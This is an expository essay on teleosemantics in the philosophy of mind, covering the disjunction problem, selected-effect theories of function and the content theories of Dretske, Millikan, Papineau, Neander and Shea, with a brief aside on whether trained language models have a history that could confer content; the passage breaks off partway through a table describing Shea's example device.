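# Teleosemantics and whether meaningful content requires a biological history

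## What does it mean for a mental state to be about something?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind about where mental states get their content. A state's content is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is correct or incorrect. For example, a belief that spring is coming is true only if spring is coming. Teleosemantic theories explain content in terms of function, in the sense that pumping blood is a function of the heart. Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Fred Dretske developed the main early versions in the 1980s. Most versions trace functions to a history of selection. They therefore imply that whether a thing has any thoughts at all depends partly on its past, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

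Errors help show what such a theory has to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a person who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. Philosophers often name mental representations in capitals, so the brain state representing the paper is CAT. The paper is the state's target, the philosopher Robert Cummins's term for whatever a state is aimed at on a given occasion. The content of CAT is *cat*, so it applies to all cats and only cats. The paper is not a cat, so the person has misrepresented it. If a real cat had gone by, a state of the same type with the same content would have been correct.

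A mental state misrepresents when it has a definite content that does not fit the facts. The content must be definite because if CAT had meant "cat or crumpled paper", the person in the street who applied it to crumpled paper would have been right. For this reason, many philosophers treat the capacity for error as a condition of representing anything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) distinguishes two things a full theory should explain, namely why a state has any content at all and why it has its particular content, such as *cat* rather than *dog*. Most of the literature is about the second, but a sceptic about machine thought is usually asking whether a machine's states have any content at all.

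### Why aboutness is puzzling

Dennett and Haugeland point out in *Intentionality* (1987) that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Most physical things are like the iceberg in this respect. The technical word for aboutness is "intentionality", which has no special connection with intending to do something. A naturalistic theory of intentionality tries to explain it in terms that the natural sciences could accept, without relying on words like "means" or "refers".

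One obstacle to explaining how thoughts are about things is that thoughts can be false. Smoke means fire in a sense that looks scientifically respectable, but this kind of meaning can't be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with a patient called Colleen. If Colleen's spots mean measles in this natural sense, then she has measles. But the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" means the same thing whether she is ill or well. Thoughts are like the sentence in this respect, so explaining how effects indicate their causes is not enough to explain thought.

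Thoughts can also be about things that are absent or that never existed. In 1957, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm used this fact to argue that aboutness cannot be a physical relation. Physical relations hold only between things that exist. For example, the sun can shine on a garden only if there is a sun and a garden. But a child can love Santa Claus even though he does not exist.

Dennett and Haugeland show why the idea of Santa in the child's mind, though it exists, is not what the child loves. Someone who wants a two-ton diamond does not want the idea of one, since she already has that. Similarly, a person who believes that London is crowded has a belief about the city, not about something in her mind. Some thoughts about things that don't exist can probably be explained as combinations of thoughts about things that do, as when a thought of a unicorn is put together from thoughts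 of horses and horns. The simpler thoughts still need to be explained, and philosophers dispute whether some of those might be empty too.

The problem of explaining how mental states can be about things is often called Brentano's problem, after Franz Brentano (1838–1917), but the label is a little misleading. Brentano wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon has an object with "intentional inexistence". He meant that the object exists *in* the mental act, as Crane explains in *Brentano on intentionality*, though many later readers took him to be talking about things that do not exist. He came to the puzzle about non-existence only in remarks published in 1911, where he observed that if one house is larger than another, both must exist, whereas a person can think of something that does not exist. The modern puzzle also starts from a world of ordinary objects that exist independently of minds,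 and Crane argues in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that Brentano did not share that starting point in 1874. The argument from intentionality against physicalism is better credited to Chisholm than to Brentano.

### The crude causal theory

The old idea that a thought is about whatever it resembles faces two problems. A photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin, Trudy, just as much, but it is still a picture of Judy. This seems to be because Judy was the one in front of the camera. Resemblance works even less well for brains. Cummins remarks in the chapter *Similarity* that looking at a red ball does not put a red sphere in anyone's head.

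The photograph example suggests that causation might explain what a mental state is about. The simplest version of this idea, which Jerry Fodor called the crude causal theory, is that states of type R represent Cs if and only if Cs cause Rs. On this theory, CAT is about cats because cats cause it. The definition mentions only causes and effects, so it meets the naturalist's demand. But the crumpled paper raises a problem for it.

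1. Suppose that CAT represents cats and nothing else.
2. On this occasion crumpled paper causes CAT.
3. According to the theory, CAT represents whatever causes it.
4. So CAT represents crumpled paper as well as cats, and its content is "cat or crumpled paper".
5. The paper fits that content, so the person has made no mistake, and the supposition in step 1 was wrong.

The same argument applies to any error, because whenever something unsuitable causes the state, the content widens to include it. Cummins makes the argument in another chapter, *Covariance II*, using the example of someone who mistakes a cat for a dog. He argues that any reason a causal theorist has for calling this a misrepresentation is a better reason for thinking that the theorist has misdescribed the content.

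The theory could exclude the paper by counting only reliable causes, since paper hardly ever makes people think of cats. Cummins raises two objections. First, paper of that shape, at that distance and in that wind, might make the person mistake it for a cat every time, so the connection is reliable once the circumstances are described fully enough. Second, some errors are reliable however they are described. If a person regularly mistakes shrews for mice, the revised theory would count her as right because shrews reliably cause her to think of mice.

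Another repair is to count only what causes the state under normal conditions. A fox may look like a dog in fog but usually does not close by in daylight, so this repair deals with many mistakes of perception. It does not help when the question "What kind of animal is Fido?" makes the listener think of a dog, because the conditions are normal. Fodor asked in 1984 why, if only dogs cause the state in good light, the state means "dog" and not "dog in good light". Nor can the theory define normal conditions as those in which people perceive things correctly, because it is supposed to explain what "correctly" means.

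Fodor's own solution depends on which causal connections rely on which. Shrews cause MOUSE only because they look like mice, so if mice did not cause MOUSE, shrews would not either. But a person could learn to tell the two apart, and then mice would still cause MOUSE after shrews had stopped. Cummins replies with a story about a girl, Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she has only practised on shrews. Her state responds to shrews because the tribe wants mice, and it would respond to a mouse only because she practised on shrews, so neither connection is the basic one. Yet she is thinking of mice. Fodor would answer that only her present dispositions count, not her training. Cummins finds this ad hoc, though he admits that he has no conclusive argument against a sufficiently careful version of Fodor's theory.

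This is part of what Fodor named the disjunction problem, the difficulty of explaining why a state that both cats and cat-like things can cause means "cat" and not "cat or cat-like thing". The problem also arises when no one is in error. Suppose Mick's talk about his childhood dog reminds Scott of his childhood cat. Scott has made no mistake, but the crude theory would give his thought the content "cat or talk of pet dogs". A related problem concerns distance. Cats cause CAT by way of reflected light and a pattern on the retina, which are also causes of CAT, so a theory must explain why the thought is about the cat and not the light or the pattern. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, treat these as separate challenges, and the need to meet both at once as a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed way of picking out the right causes without relying on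 some notion of meaning.

### Original and borrowed content

The disjunction problem is easy to solve for some things. A red octagon at a junction means "stop" and not "stop or slow down" because people gave it that meaning. The sign has borrowed content, which is content that a thing has only because of the thoughts, intentions or conventions of others. Much of the literature calls this derived intentionality.

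Thoughts cannot all get their content in this way. As John Haugeland pointed out in 1985, words mean what they do because of what people think, and explaining the meaning of thoughts by the meaning of thoughts would be circular. Thoughts also don't seem to need an arrangement, since people could think about stopping at junctions before anyone had put up a sign. So some states seem to have original content, which is content that does not depend on anyone's interpretation or on other contentful states.

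Dennett and Haugeland test the distinction on a vending machine. The machine is built to accept American quarters and goes into a certain internal state whenever it accepts a coin. Some metal slugs will put it into the same state. It counts as a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters or slugs, because of the purpose its designers and owners have for it, not because of anything in its mechanism. If they ship it to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which for some years were struck from the same stock as quarters, the same physical state will be correct when a quarter-balboa causes it and a mistake when a quarter does.

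People who believe in original content regard machines as mere tools and human thought as different in kind. Dennett and Haugeland disagree and recommend giving up the intuition that mental representations have original content while pictures and maps have only derived content. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, in *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), reply that Dennett's arguments fail to show that thoughts lack original content. The disagreement is over whether there is always a fact about what a person is thinking that does not depend on how anyone interprets her. Most teleosemantic theories are attempts to say what such a fact could consist in. Dennett and Haugeland also accept that aboutness needs an explanation in natural terms.

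### The teleosemantic proposal

According to teleosemantics, the functions of mental states, or of the systems that make or use them, at least partly determine what those states are about, and so what would make them correct or incorrect. Most versions of the theory take these to be etiological functions, which are the effects for which selection favoured earlier things of the same type.

This proposal is attractive for the case in the street because functions do not change with every new cause. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping. Likewise, if CAT's function has to do with cats, crumpled paper can trigger it any number of times without becoming part of its content. The proposal as it stands does not settle the harder question of whether a function can be that specific.

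The functions also can't depend on a designer's intentions. A trackpad has the function of moving a cursor because somebody intended it to, but intentions themselves have content, so a theory that explained the content of thoughts by functions of this kind would be circular. Natural selection is the standard example of a source of functions because it involves no intentions, although several theorists allow that learning can confer functions too.

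On a theory of this sort, content depends partly on history. Two physically identical creatures could differ in what their states are about because they have different histories. A thing with no history of selection would have no functions of the relevant kind and, if content requires such functions, no thoughts, however intelligently it behaved. This is why people ask whether something without a biological past could think, in the sense of having states with content. It also brings teleosemantics closer to life-mind continuity, the claim that mind depends on or resembles life. The theories are not usually meant as accounts of consciousness, and philosophers disagree about whether the history of selection has to be biological.

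An animal such as a toad has the kind of history that teleosemantics requires, but it is hard to say exactly what its states are about. Swampman, an imagined molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that comes into being by chance, has no such history, and Artiga (2012) describes the case as an objection to Millikan's and Papineau's theories. A trained network has a different kind of history. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likens the training of large language models (networks trained to predict text) to natural selection. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo (2023) argues that some of these models, particularly those fine-tuned on human feedback, have the causal history required for meaning of their own.

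## What gives a part or a trait its function?

A theory that explains error in terms of functions must allow a thing to have a function without performing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joe's pineal gland, which is malfunctioning if damage has left it unable to secrete melatonin, because secreting melatonin is still its function. If its function were whatever it tends to do, the damaged gland would have lost that function and would not be malfunctioning. Likewise, if the function of CAT were whatever it tends to do, that function could include responding to crumpled paper, and the theory would again be unable to explain why that response is an error.

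### Why present dispositions are not enough

Several philosophers have tried to define a thing's function by its dispositions, meaning what it would do in given circumstances. A lamp, for example, is disposed to light if someone presses the switch. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) objects that these definitions cannot deal with defective things. A broken can opener may not open a can however hard anyone forces it, but its function is still to open cans. Likewise, a diseased heart may be unable to pump blood, but its function is still to pump it.

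One reply is that a diseased heart has the function of pumping because it belongs to a category whose members can mostly pump. Millikan asks what makes it belong to that category. Similarity does not seem to, since driftwood can closely resemble an oar without being one, and a can opener built on a new principle may look like no earlier can opener. Also, in some categories most members fail to perform their function. Perhaps most mating displays, for example, attract no mate, but attracting mates is still what they are for.

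Another reply is that a thing's function is what it is disposed to do under normal conditions. As with the causal theory of content, it would be circular to define normal conditions as those in which the thing works properly. If they are the average conditions for the species, then throwing every mouse except one, Amos, into outer space would make the conditions there normal for mice, and Amos's main disposition under normal conditions would be to explode. If they are the best conditions for a mouse's survival, they include a world without cats. Millikan concludes that normal conditions must be something like the ones in which the dispositions of earlier mice actually helped them survive, and which conditions those were is a fact about history.

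Millikan's argument is strong against simple dispositional accounts, but it doesn't show that history is the only alternative. Other philosophers have tried to account for malfunction without appealing to history. Millikan chooses history mainly because a historical definition gets the actual cases right.

Defining functions by dispositions also gives things too many of them. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, points out that the liver can house parasitic flukes, which contributes to the body's capacity to die of them, but housing flukes is not what livers are for. Similarly, a bit of dirt stuck in a pipe may act as a one-way valve. The valves in human veins do the same thing but, unlike the dirt, they are there because they do it. So the functions teleosemantics needs should help explain why a thing is there.

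### Wright's analysis

It may seem odd that an effect could explain the presence of its own cause. The philosopher Larry Wright built this idea into a definition. In the 1976 version, which an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses, Z is the function of X if and only if:

1. Z is a result of X's being there.
2. X is there because it results in Z.

Wright wanted the definition to cover artefacts as well as organs, and to suit believers in divine creation as well as believers in evolution. He therefore left open how X's results explain its presence.

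The first condition makes it hard to see how anything could malfunction, since a stopped heart does not circulate blood. The second condition is too loose. Suppose a man grips a pole, electricity runs through him as a result, and the current prevents him from letting go. Both conditions are met, so the account implies that the function of his holding on is to let electricity run through him.

Wright accepted in 2010 that his original analysis had this consequence. He added a requirement that the result be a "virtue", which for natural selection means an adaptive effect. Most later theorists instead dropped the first condition and replaced the second with a requirement of selection. On their view the man's grip has no function, because it does not descend from earlier grips that spread by conducting electricity.

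The encyclopedia treats Wright's analysis as the first developed etiological theory by a philosopher, but Millikan denies any overlap with her own theory. Wright held that "X is there because it does Z" does not reduce to a claim about what things like X did in the past. Millikan objects that he never explains how what X does now could cause X to be there now.

### Selection for an effect

Selection solves the puzzle of how a trait's effects can explain why the trait exists. The philosopher Justin Garson uses the example of zebra stripes, which according to the leading theory deter biting flies. Zebras have stripes today partly because stripes deterred flies in the past, so striped zebras left more offspring than zebras without stripes. The stripes on a living zebra are thus explained by the effects of earlier stripes, not by their own. Garson thinks that this explains why stripes are found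 among zebras at all, but not why a particular zebra has them, which depends on how that animal inherited and developed its stripes.

Selection also separates functions from side effects. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well also had hearts that thumped, so in one sense selection favoured thumping hearts. But an animal with a silent heart would presumably have done just as well, while an animal whose heart thumped without moving blood would have died. There was selection *for* pumping, meaning that hearts spread because they pumped. The thumping is a side effect, even though doctors can learn a lot from it.

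### Neander's and Millikan's definitions

Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, argues that biology needs a notion of function with a built-in standard, and that this notion is historical. Her definition has three parts, which can be illustrated with a particular person's heart. First, the heart's function is something that earlier items of its type did. This heart need not be able to do it, so the definition allows for malfunction. Second, doing it must have contributed to the inclusive fitness of the person's ancestors, a measure of reproductive success that also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction. Third, this contribution must have caused natural selection to favour the genotype (genetic make-up) that hearts express. Pumping meets all three conditions, while thumping meets only the first.

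Griffiths criticised a version of the definition that required the effect to make the genotype more common. He describes a model from evolutionary theory in which some animals, called Doves, settle disputes by posturing, and retreat if attacked. Then Hawks arrive, which fight hard enough to cause serious injury. The proportion of Doves falls but levels off, because Hawks do badly once there are many other Hawks to fight. Doves survive in the population because they avoid injury, so avoiding injury becomes a function of their behaviour while the behaviour is becoming rarer. The version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes requires only that natural selection favoured the genotype.

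Millikan's term "proper function" applies to much more than organs. "Proper" here comes from the Latin *proprius*, meaning "one's own". In Millikan's rough statement, meeting at least one of two conditions is necessary, and close to sufficient, for a thing to have a proper function F.

The first condition requires the thing to be a reproduction of earlier things, such as a copy or a copy of a copy. Those earlier things must actually have performed F, partly because of the properties that were copied, and the thing must exist because they did. An ordinary human heart meets this condition for pumping, and a greeting ritual meets it for greeting if people keep repeating it because it has worked.

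The second condition is that the thing was produced by something that already has F as a proper function and that normally performs F by producing things of this kind. Millikan calls the resulting function a derived proper function. The can opener built on a new principle is not a copy of any earlier can opener, but it can get a function from its maker's purposes, which on her theory have proper functions of their own. A producer working under abnormal conditions may make something that cannot perform its function.

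Neander wrote her definition for physiology, and it mentions organisms, ancestors and genotypes. Millikan's mentions none of these, and she applies it to words, customs and learned behaviour. Whether a function requires a *biological* history therefore depends on which etiological definition a theorist adopts.

### Is this what "function" means?

William Harvey said in the seventeenth century that the heart's function was to pump blood, and he knew nothing about natural selection. Wright and several other philosophers argued from this that natural selection cannot be part of the definition of "function". Millikan replies that her definition is theoretical, like the definition of water as H2O, and is not meant to capture what people have in mind when they use the word. The water that people drank long before there was any chemistry was still H2O. Neander defends conceptual analysis against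 Millikan, but she analyses the concept used by present-day biologists, who know about natural selection.

Even a theoretical definition of function can be too broad. Garson discusses Mark Bedau's argument that clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection under certain conditions. But a crystal that fails to split in two is not malfunctioning. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine in which smoother ball bearings are more likely to fall into gaps, where the machine duplicates them. The smooth bearings come to outnumber the others, but it would be strange to say that their smoothness has a function.

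Millikan thinks that imaginary counterexamples are the wrong test for a theoretical definition. This is a fair answer to Schaffner's imaginary machine, but it is less convincing for crystals, which exist. Garson also wants a theoretical definition, but he thinks it should broadly fit how biologists talk, and biologists do not describe crystals or rocks as malfunctioning. He proposes that functions arise only in populations whose members affect each other's chances of surviving or reproducing. Critics have called this restriction arbitrary or argued that it still assigns functions to things that should not have them. So it is not settled whether every history of selection confers functions, and this matters for any non-living system with such a history.

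### Traits that have lost a function

The ancestors of penguins and emus had forelimbs that selection favoured for flight, but flight is not a function of a penguin's flippers or an emu's tiny wings. Biologists call a trait vestigial if it has lost a function. A definition of function that counted any past selection would give vestigial traits functions they no longer have.

Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed "modern history" versions of the theory, in which only recent selection determines a trait's function. According to Griffiths, an effect is a function of a trait if we have to cite the effect's contribution to fitness to explain why the trait is still found in the population. In an example he takes from Darwin, certain primates bared their teeth to prepare for an attack, and the gesture later acquired the function of expressing anger. In humans it only expresses anger,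 and is vestigial with respect to attack.

Even very old traits can have been selected for recently. Once every member of a species has a heart, selection still removes mutations that make hearts pump less well. But this happens only if such mutations occur. In *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, Schwartz objects that a trait with an obvious function may have faced no competing variants for some time, or may have survived because of selection for some other effect. On the modern history view, it would then have lost its function even though it was as useful as before. Schwartz suggests that a trait can keep its function in these cases by remaining useful.

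This seems a reasonable repair, but it means that recent selection alone no longer determines a trait's function. The choice between these versions also affects theories of content. If a state's content depends on recent selection, the same type of brain state could come to represent something different over many generations without any physical change.

### The circularity objection

Neander's definition refers to earlier items "of X's type", so it needs an account of what makes two items belong to the same type. Suppose a thing counts as a heart because its function is to pump blood. On Neander's definition, it has that function because earlier hearts pumped blood. Then we can't identify the thing's type without knowing its function, or its function without knowing its type. Bence Nanay raised this worry in 2011.

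Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg replied in 2012 with a procedure that does not start from functional types. To find out whether a trait has the function of doing Z, as the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, one should:

1. Trace the trait's lineage, which is the series of ancestral and descendent traits that the mechanisms of inheritance connect.
2. Divide the lineage at the points where selection for Z started and stopped.
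3. Check whether there was selection for Z in the segment to which the trait belongs. If there was none, Z is not its function.

The emu's wings descend from the forelimbs of its ancestors. Selection for flight began at some point in this lineage and later stopped. The emu's wings come after that selection stopped, so flight is not their function. This reasoning doesn't require knowing beforehand what the wings are for.

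The reply also answers Millikan's question about the diseased heart, which belongs with healthy hearts because it is part of the same lineage, whether or not it can pump. The function and the functional type both depend on the history, so neither has to come first. This works as long as biologists can trace a trait through inheritance without relying on its function, as they seem to do when they identify a bat's wing and a human arm as versions of the same limb. Selection for flight may have faded gradually, which would make some of the dividing points vague but would not make the account circular.

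### How teleosemantics differs from functionalism

Philosophers of mind also use the word "function" in another sense. Functionalism is the view that a state is a belief or a pain because of its causal role, which is roughly what causes it and what it causes. If this role consists of dispositions that the state actually has, then a state cannot have a role it is unable to play. The dirt in the pipe and the valve in the vein may have the same causal role, even though only the valve can malfunction.

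Functionalists usually hold that different materials can play the same role, so a creature with a very different brain could still be in pain. Teleosemantics, a kind of "teleo-functionalism", is compatible with this. The wings of insects and birds are made of different materials and evolved separately, but both have the function of flight. But unlike ordinary functionalism, teleosemantics bases a thing's function on its past rather than its present causal role. The theory therefore gives no reason to deny thoughts to a machine for being made of metal, though it may give a reason to deny them because of how the machine came about.

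The contrast is less sharp in practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some functionalists defined mental states by their *normal* causal roles, partly to allow for people in whom the states do not play those roles. And a selected effect can be described as a disposition that selection favoured. But a functionalist who relies on normal roles has to say what makes them normal, and the example of Amos suggests this is hard to do without history. Garson cites Neander's observation that the main rival theories of content also rely at some point on notions such as "proper" or "normal" functioning.

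### In what sense are functions normative?

Philosophers often call functions normative because they set a standard that a thing can fail to meet. Saying that a heart is supposed to pump can suggest that it *ought* to, and David Hume warned against deriving claims about what ought to be from claims about what is. But most teleosemanticists mean only that a thing with a function can malfunction. Statistical norms are similarly weak, since a person can be below average height without having done anything wrong.

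Some functions are not good for the organism. Griffiths describes genes that subvert cell division so that they end up in more than their share of the sex cells. These genes can persist even when having two copies is disastrous for the animal. On his account, the trait that spreads such a gene has a function relative to that gene, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to want the trait to succeed.

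Functions in this sense also meet a requirement of a theory of original content, because they do not depend on anyone's values or interests. But a heart's failure to pump is not a false statement or thought, so teleosemantics still has to explain how a standard for working properly could become a standard for truth.

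## How could a function fix what a state represents?

The main teleosemantic theories differ mostly in how they identify the condition that makes a state correct. Some identify it by what the state is supposed to respond to, and others by what has to be true for the state to be useful. Each theory can usefully be treated as a procedure for finding out what a state is about.

### Indication and recruitment

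Dretske's theory starts from a relation he calls indication, which is close to the sense in which smoke means fire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, an event of type R indicates that C is the case if and only if:

1. C is the case.
2. The probability of C, given R, is one, or P(C | R) = 1, as long as certain background conditions hold.

Dretske calls the background conditions "channel conditions". In one of his examples, the doorbells in his neighbourhood ring only when somebody is ringing them, so a ring indicates that somebody is at the door. This regularity need not be a law of nature. If people started making doorbells out of nuts, squirrels might ring them too, and a ring would no longer indicate a visitor. C also need not cause R, because the two could have a common cause.

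Indication cannot be mistaken, so Dretske appeals to functions to explain how a state can misrepresent. Roughly, Rs represent Cs if and only if selection or learning recruited Rs for indicating Cs and for causing some bodily movement. For example, part of the visual system may go into different states for lines at different angles. Each state represents what it indicated when the system acquired its function. If a state indicated vertical lines then, it misrepresents when a tilted line causes it later.

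The trouble is that Dretske's definition seems to rule out errors while recruitment is still going on. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains why:

1. Selection can favour Rs for indicating Cs only if some Rs do indicate Cs.
2. If some Rs indicate Cs in a certain place and period, then P(C | R) = 1 in that place and period.
3. So no R occurs there without a C.
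4. So there are no errors there until recruitment is over.

A child learning to recognise dogs would have to make no mistakes until she had finished learning, which is hard to believe. Dretske could reply that the mistakes happen only when the channel conditions fail. He would then have to specify these conditions without circularity and without mentioning states that already have content, such as the perceiver's paying attention. He could also accept a probability below one. Some of his remarks suggest this, but he never developed the idea, and his 1981 book argues against it.

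Millikan objects even to the looser version. A correlation between RED states and red things is a general fact about human visual systems, and her own visual system can't have the function of ensuring that other people's visual systems go into the state RED only when they face something red. She thinks that states produced by a properly working visual system do carry information, but only as a side effect, like the thumping of the heart.

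Dretske worried more about creatures with only one way of detecting what they need, such as bacteria that find water low in oxygen by following a magnetic field. Their states might represent the field rather than the water. In 1986 he proposed that only creatures able to learn any number of new ways of detecting a thing have states with a definite content. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, so a creature can learn only finitely many ways. The proposal also implies that innate perceptual systems cannot misrepresent, and by 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped it as a general requirement.

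### Producers and consumers

Millikan asks what a representation has to correspond to in order to be useful. On her view, a representation always stands between a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which responds to it. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, illustrate this with beavers, which slap their tails on the water when there is danger. The beaver that slaps its tail is the producer, and the beavers that hear the slap and flee are the consumers. Producers and consumers can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that controls its movements.

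To find out what the slap means, we can proceed as follows:

1. Identify the function of the consumers' response. Fleeing has the function of getting beavers away from danger.
2. Consider the past occasions on which the response did this and so led selection to preserve it.
3. Ask how the slaps had to correspond to the world for the response to succeed on those occasions. There had to be danger at the time and place of the slap, because otherwise the beavers were wasting energy.

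A beaver's tail slap means that there is danger here and now. Millikan calls danger a Normal condition for the other beavers' response, meaning a condition that has to be included in a general explanation of how the response did its job in the past. She capitalizes "Normal" because it does not mean "usual". Even if most slaps were false alarms, danger would still be a Normal condition, because the occasions when there was danger explain why beavers still slap and flee. Millikan therefore does not need perfect correlations or channel conditions.

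Beavers also need oxygen to flee, but the slap does not mean that there is oxygen. Millikan's explanation is that representations come in sets, and that a "mapping rule" connects the members of a set with different states of the world. The rule connects slaps at different times and places with danger at those times and places, but the presence of oxygen doesn't change from one slap to another.

The honeybee's waggle dance has a more complex rule. The direction and length of part of the dance correspond to the direction and distance of nectar, and the bees that watch the dance fly accordingly. As Millikan observed, the rule also covers a dance at an angle that no bee has ever used. Such a dance has content because it belongs to a system of dances whose correspondence with nectar explains why bees still dance.

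The account so far covers representations that can be true or false. Desires and commands have the function of getting a consumer to bring something about, and their content is what they are supposed to bring about. Beaver slaps and bee dances both represent a fact and direct behavior. A slap, for example, warns of danger and directs other beavers to take cover. Millikan calls such signals "pushmi-pullyu representations".

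It is less clear that brains contain separate producers and consumers. Peter Godfrey-Smith points to research on rat navigation suggesting that no separate system in the rat's brain reads its internal map. Ryder and colleagues report that Millikan accepts this. She replies that producers and consumers can share parts and do several jobs at once. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to apply, because we must decide which brain processes make up the consumer before we can identify its function.

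Millikan now rejects the claim, made by many philosophers, that her theory makes content depend only on a representation's consumer. In 1989 she wrote that the way a representation is produced is irrelevant to its content, but her later work gives producers a larger role.

### Starting from desires

Papineau also thinks that use determines content, and puts the idea in a general form in *Teleosemantics* (2016). Suppose a consumer has the biological purpose of achieving some end E, and responds to a state R with behaviour B. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures B leads to E. Vervet monkeys in Kenya, for example, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They respond to one of the calls by looking up, which is the right thing to do if an eagle is coming. So that call means "eagle", even if passing clouds and aeroplanes set it off more often than eagles do.

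Humans pursue many different ends, and the same belief can serve any of them. Papineau's earlier work therefore starts from desires. This is unusual, because most discussions of teleosemantics concentrate on belief-like states, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* point out. Suppose that someone is hungry and goes to look in the fridge. His theory finds the content of her belief in three steps:

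1. Find the content of her desire, which is the effect that natural selection or learning favoured it for producing. In this case the effect is that she gets food.
2. Identify what the belief and the desire together cause her to do, which is to go to the fridge.
3. Ask what would guarantee that this action satisfies the desire. The answer is that there is food in the fridge, so that is what she believes.

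A desire for food has many useful effects, including eating, absorbing nutrients and eventually having descendants. Papineau says its content depends on its *specific* function, which is roughly the most immediate effect that is its own job rather than that of another part of the organism. A desire for water has fulfilled its specific function once the water is in the body, even if the stomach then fails to absorb it.

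People can also get what they want by acting on false beliefs. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream has dried up, but the monkey comes across a pool on the way and satisfies its thirst. The belief has still not performed its function, which is to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. So the content of a belief is a condition that would guarantee the action's success, not just any condition under which the action happens to succeed.

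But no single belief guarantees success. The hungry person also has to be right about where the fridge is. Papineau therefore applies the theory to whole sets of beliefs, then compares sets that share a belief. If the belief about food guides her to the kitchen in one house and to the garage in another, we can separate what it contributes from what her beliefs about the fridge's location contribute. Even so, she might fail when all her beliefs are true, because of something she has no beliefs about, such as a lack of oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the theory needs a further change, but that it is unclear what the change should be.

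### Responding to causes

Millikan and Papineau have both argued that a representation's function cannot concern its causes, because functions are effects. Karen Neander disagrees. She points out that responding to something means being caused by it to do something, and selection can favour a system for responding in a certain way. For example, selection may have favoured a visual system partly because red things caused it to go into the state RED. If so, the system has the function of going into RED in response to red things, and RED represents red.

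However, red things affect the eye only by way of the light that they reflect. Selection therefore also favoured the system for responding to that light, and so far nothing shows that RED is about the surface of a tomato and not the light coming from it. Neander deals with this by adding a second condition. On her theory, a perceptual state R of a system S represents C, and not some cause closer to the system, if:

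1. Selection favoured S for producing Rs in response to Cs.
2. If selection favoured S for producing Rs in response to the closer cause as well, this was because responding to the closer cause was a means of responding to Cs, and not the other way round.

The visual system responds to the tomato by responding to the light, and not the other way round, so RED is about the tomato's colour. Neander also requires a kind of similarity between the relations among perceptual states and the relations among the things they represent, though the other two conditions mostly determine what a state represents.

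Her theory avoids Dretske's difficulty with recruitment, because selection can favour a response that sometimes goes wrong. RED misrepresents whenever something that is not red causes it, as in some illusions of colour contrast, and such errors could also have occurred while the visual system was evolving.

Neander and Millikan disagree about what perceptual states represent. On Neander's theory, if an animal's eyes cannot respond to whether something is nutritious, its visual states do not represent anything as nutritious, because selection can't favour a system for a sensitivity it never had. On Millikan's theory they can, because the food has to be nutritious for eating it to help. Paul Pietroski's imaginary kimu, whose attraction to red things happens to keep them away from predators, represent red on Neander's theory and the absence of predators on Millikan's. Neander thinks her answer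 fits the science of vision better, since on the leading theories the brain represents the visible surfaces of objects before it represents properties that matter more directly to survival.

Millikan replies with an example in which someone infers from misleading evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. The belief is true by accident and carries no information about where Dennett is, but it is just as useful as if it did. Millikan concludes that selection favours systems for producing true representations, however they come to be true.

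This objection is weaker against a theory of perception than against a theory of belief. Neander can allow for accidental truth, because RED keeps its content whatever causes it on a given occasion. If a blow to the head puts someone into RED while she is facing a tomato, the state is true even though her visual system is not working properly.

Other critics have attacked the requirement that a state's content be among its causes. Todd Ganson argues that people see how far away things are partly by using cues that correlate with distance but are not caused by it. If he is right, it is hard to explain on Neander's theory how the resulting visual states can be about distance.

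### Explaining success at a task

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, draws on both approaches. He starts from what a system achieves and asks which relations between its internal states and the world explain how it does so. The achievements that matter are its "task functions", which are outcomes that the system produces robustly (in response to different inputs and in different conditions) and that natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has helped to stabilise. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation.

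Correlation is one relation that can explain success. Shea says that an item a's being in state F carries correlational information about b's being in state G if and only if P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb), which means that the first state makes some difference to the probability of the second. This requirement is much weaker than Dretske's.

A correlation is exploitable if, within some regions, a's being F always raises the probability that b is G, or always lowers it, for a single reason. Suppose a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria. Someone who has been ill after eating green meat might also avoid leaves of that colour. If the leaves contain an unrelated poison, she is right to avoid them, but only by accident, because the correlation she learned does not extend to leaves.

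Most exploitable correlations are still irrelevant to content. Shea calls the relevant ones unmediated explanatory information, or UE information. This is exploitable correlational information, carried by a system's components, that plays an unmediated role in explaining how the algorithm they implement enables the system to perform its task functions. A correlation between a component and a condition plays a mediated role if the explanation must also mention a further correlation between that condition and something else. On this theory, a component R represents a condition C if R carries UE information about C.

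Shea illustrates this with a simple device that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. It has four relevant components:

| Component | What it correlates with |
|---|---|
| r | the device's position on the line |
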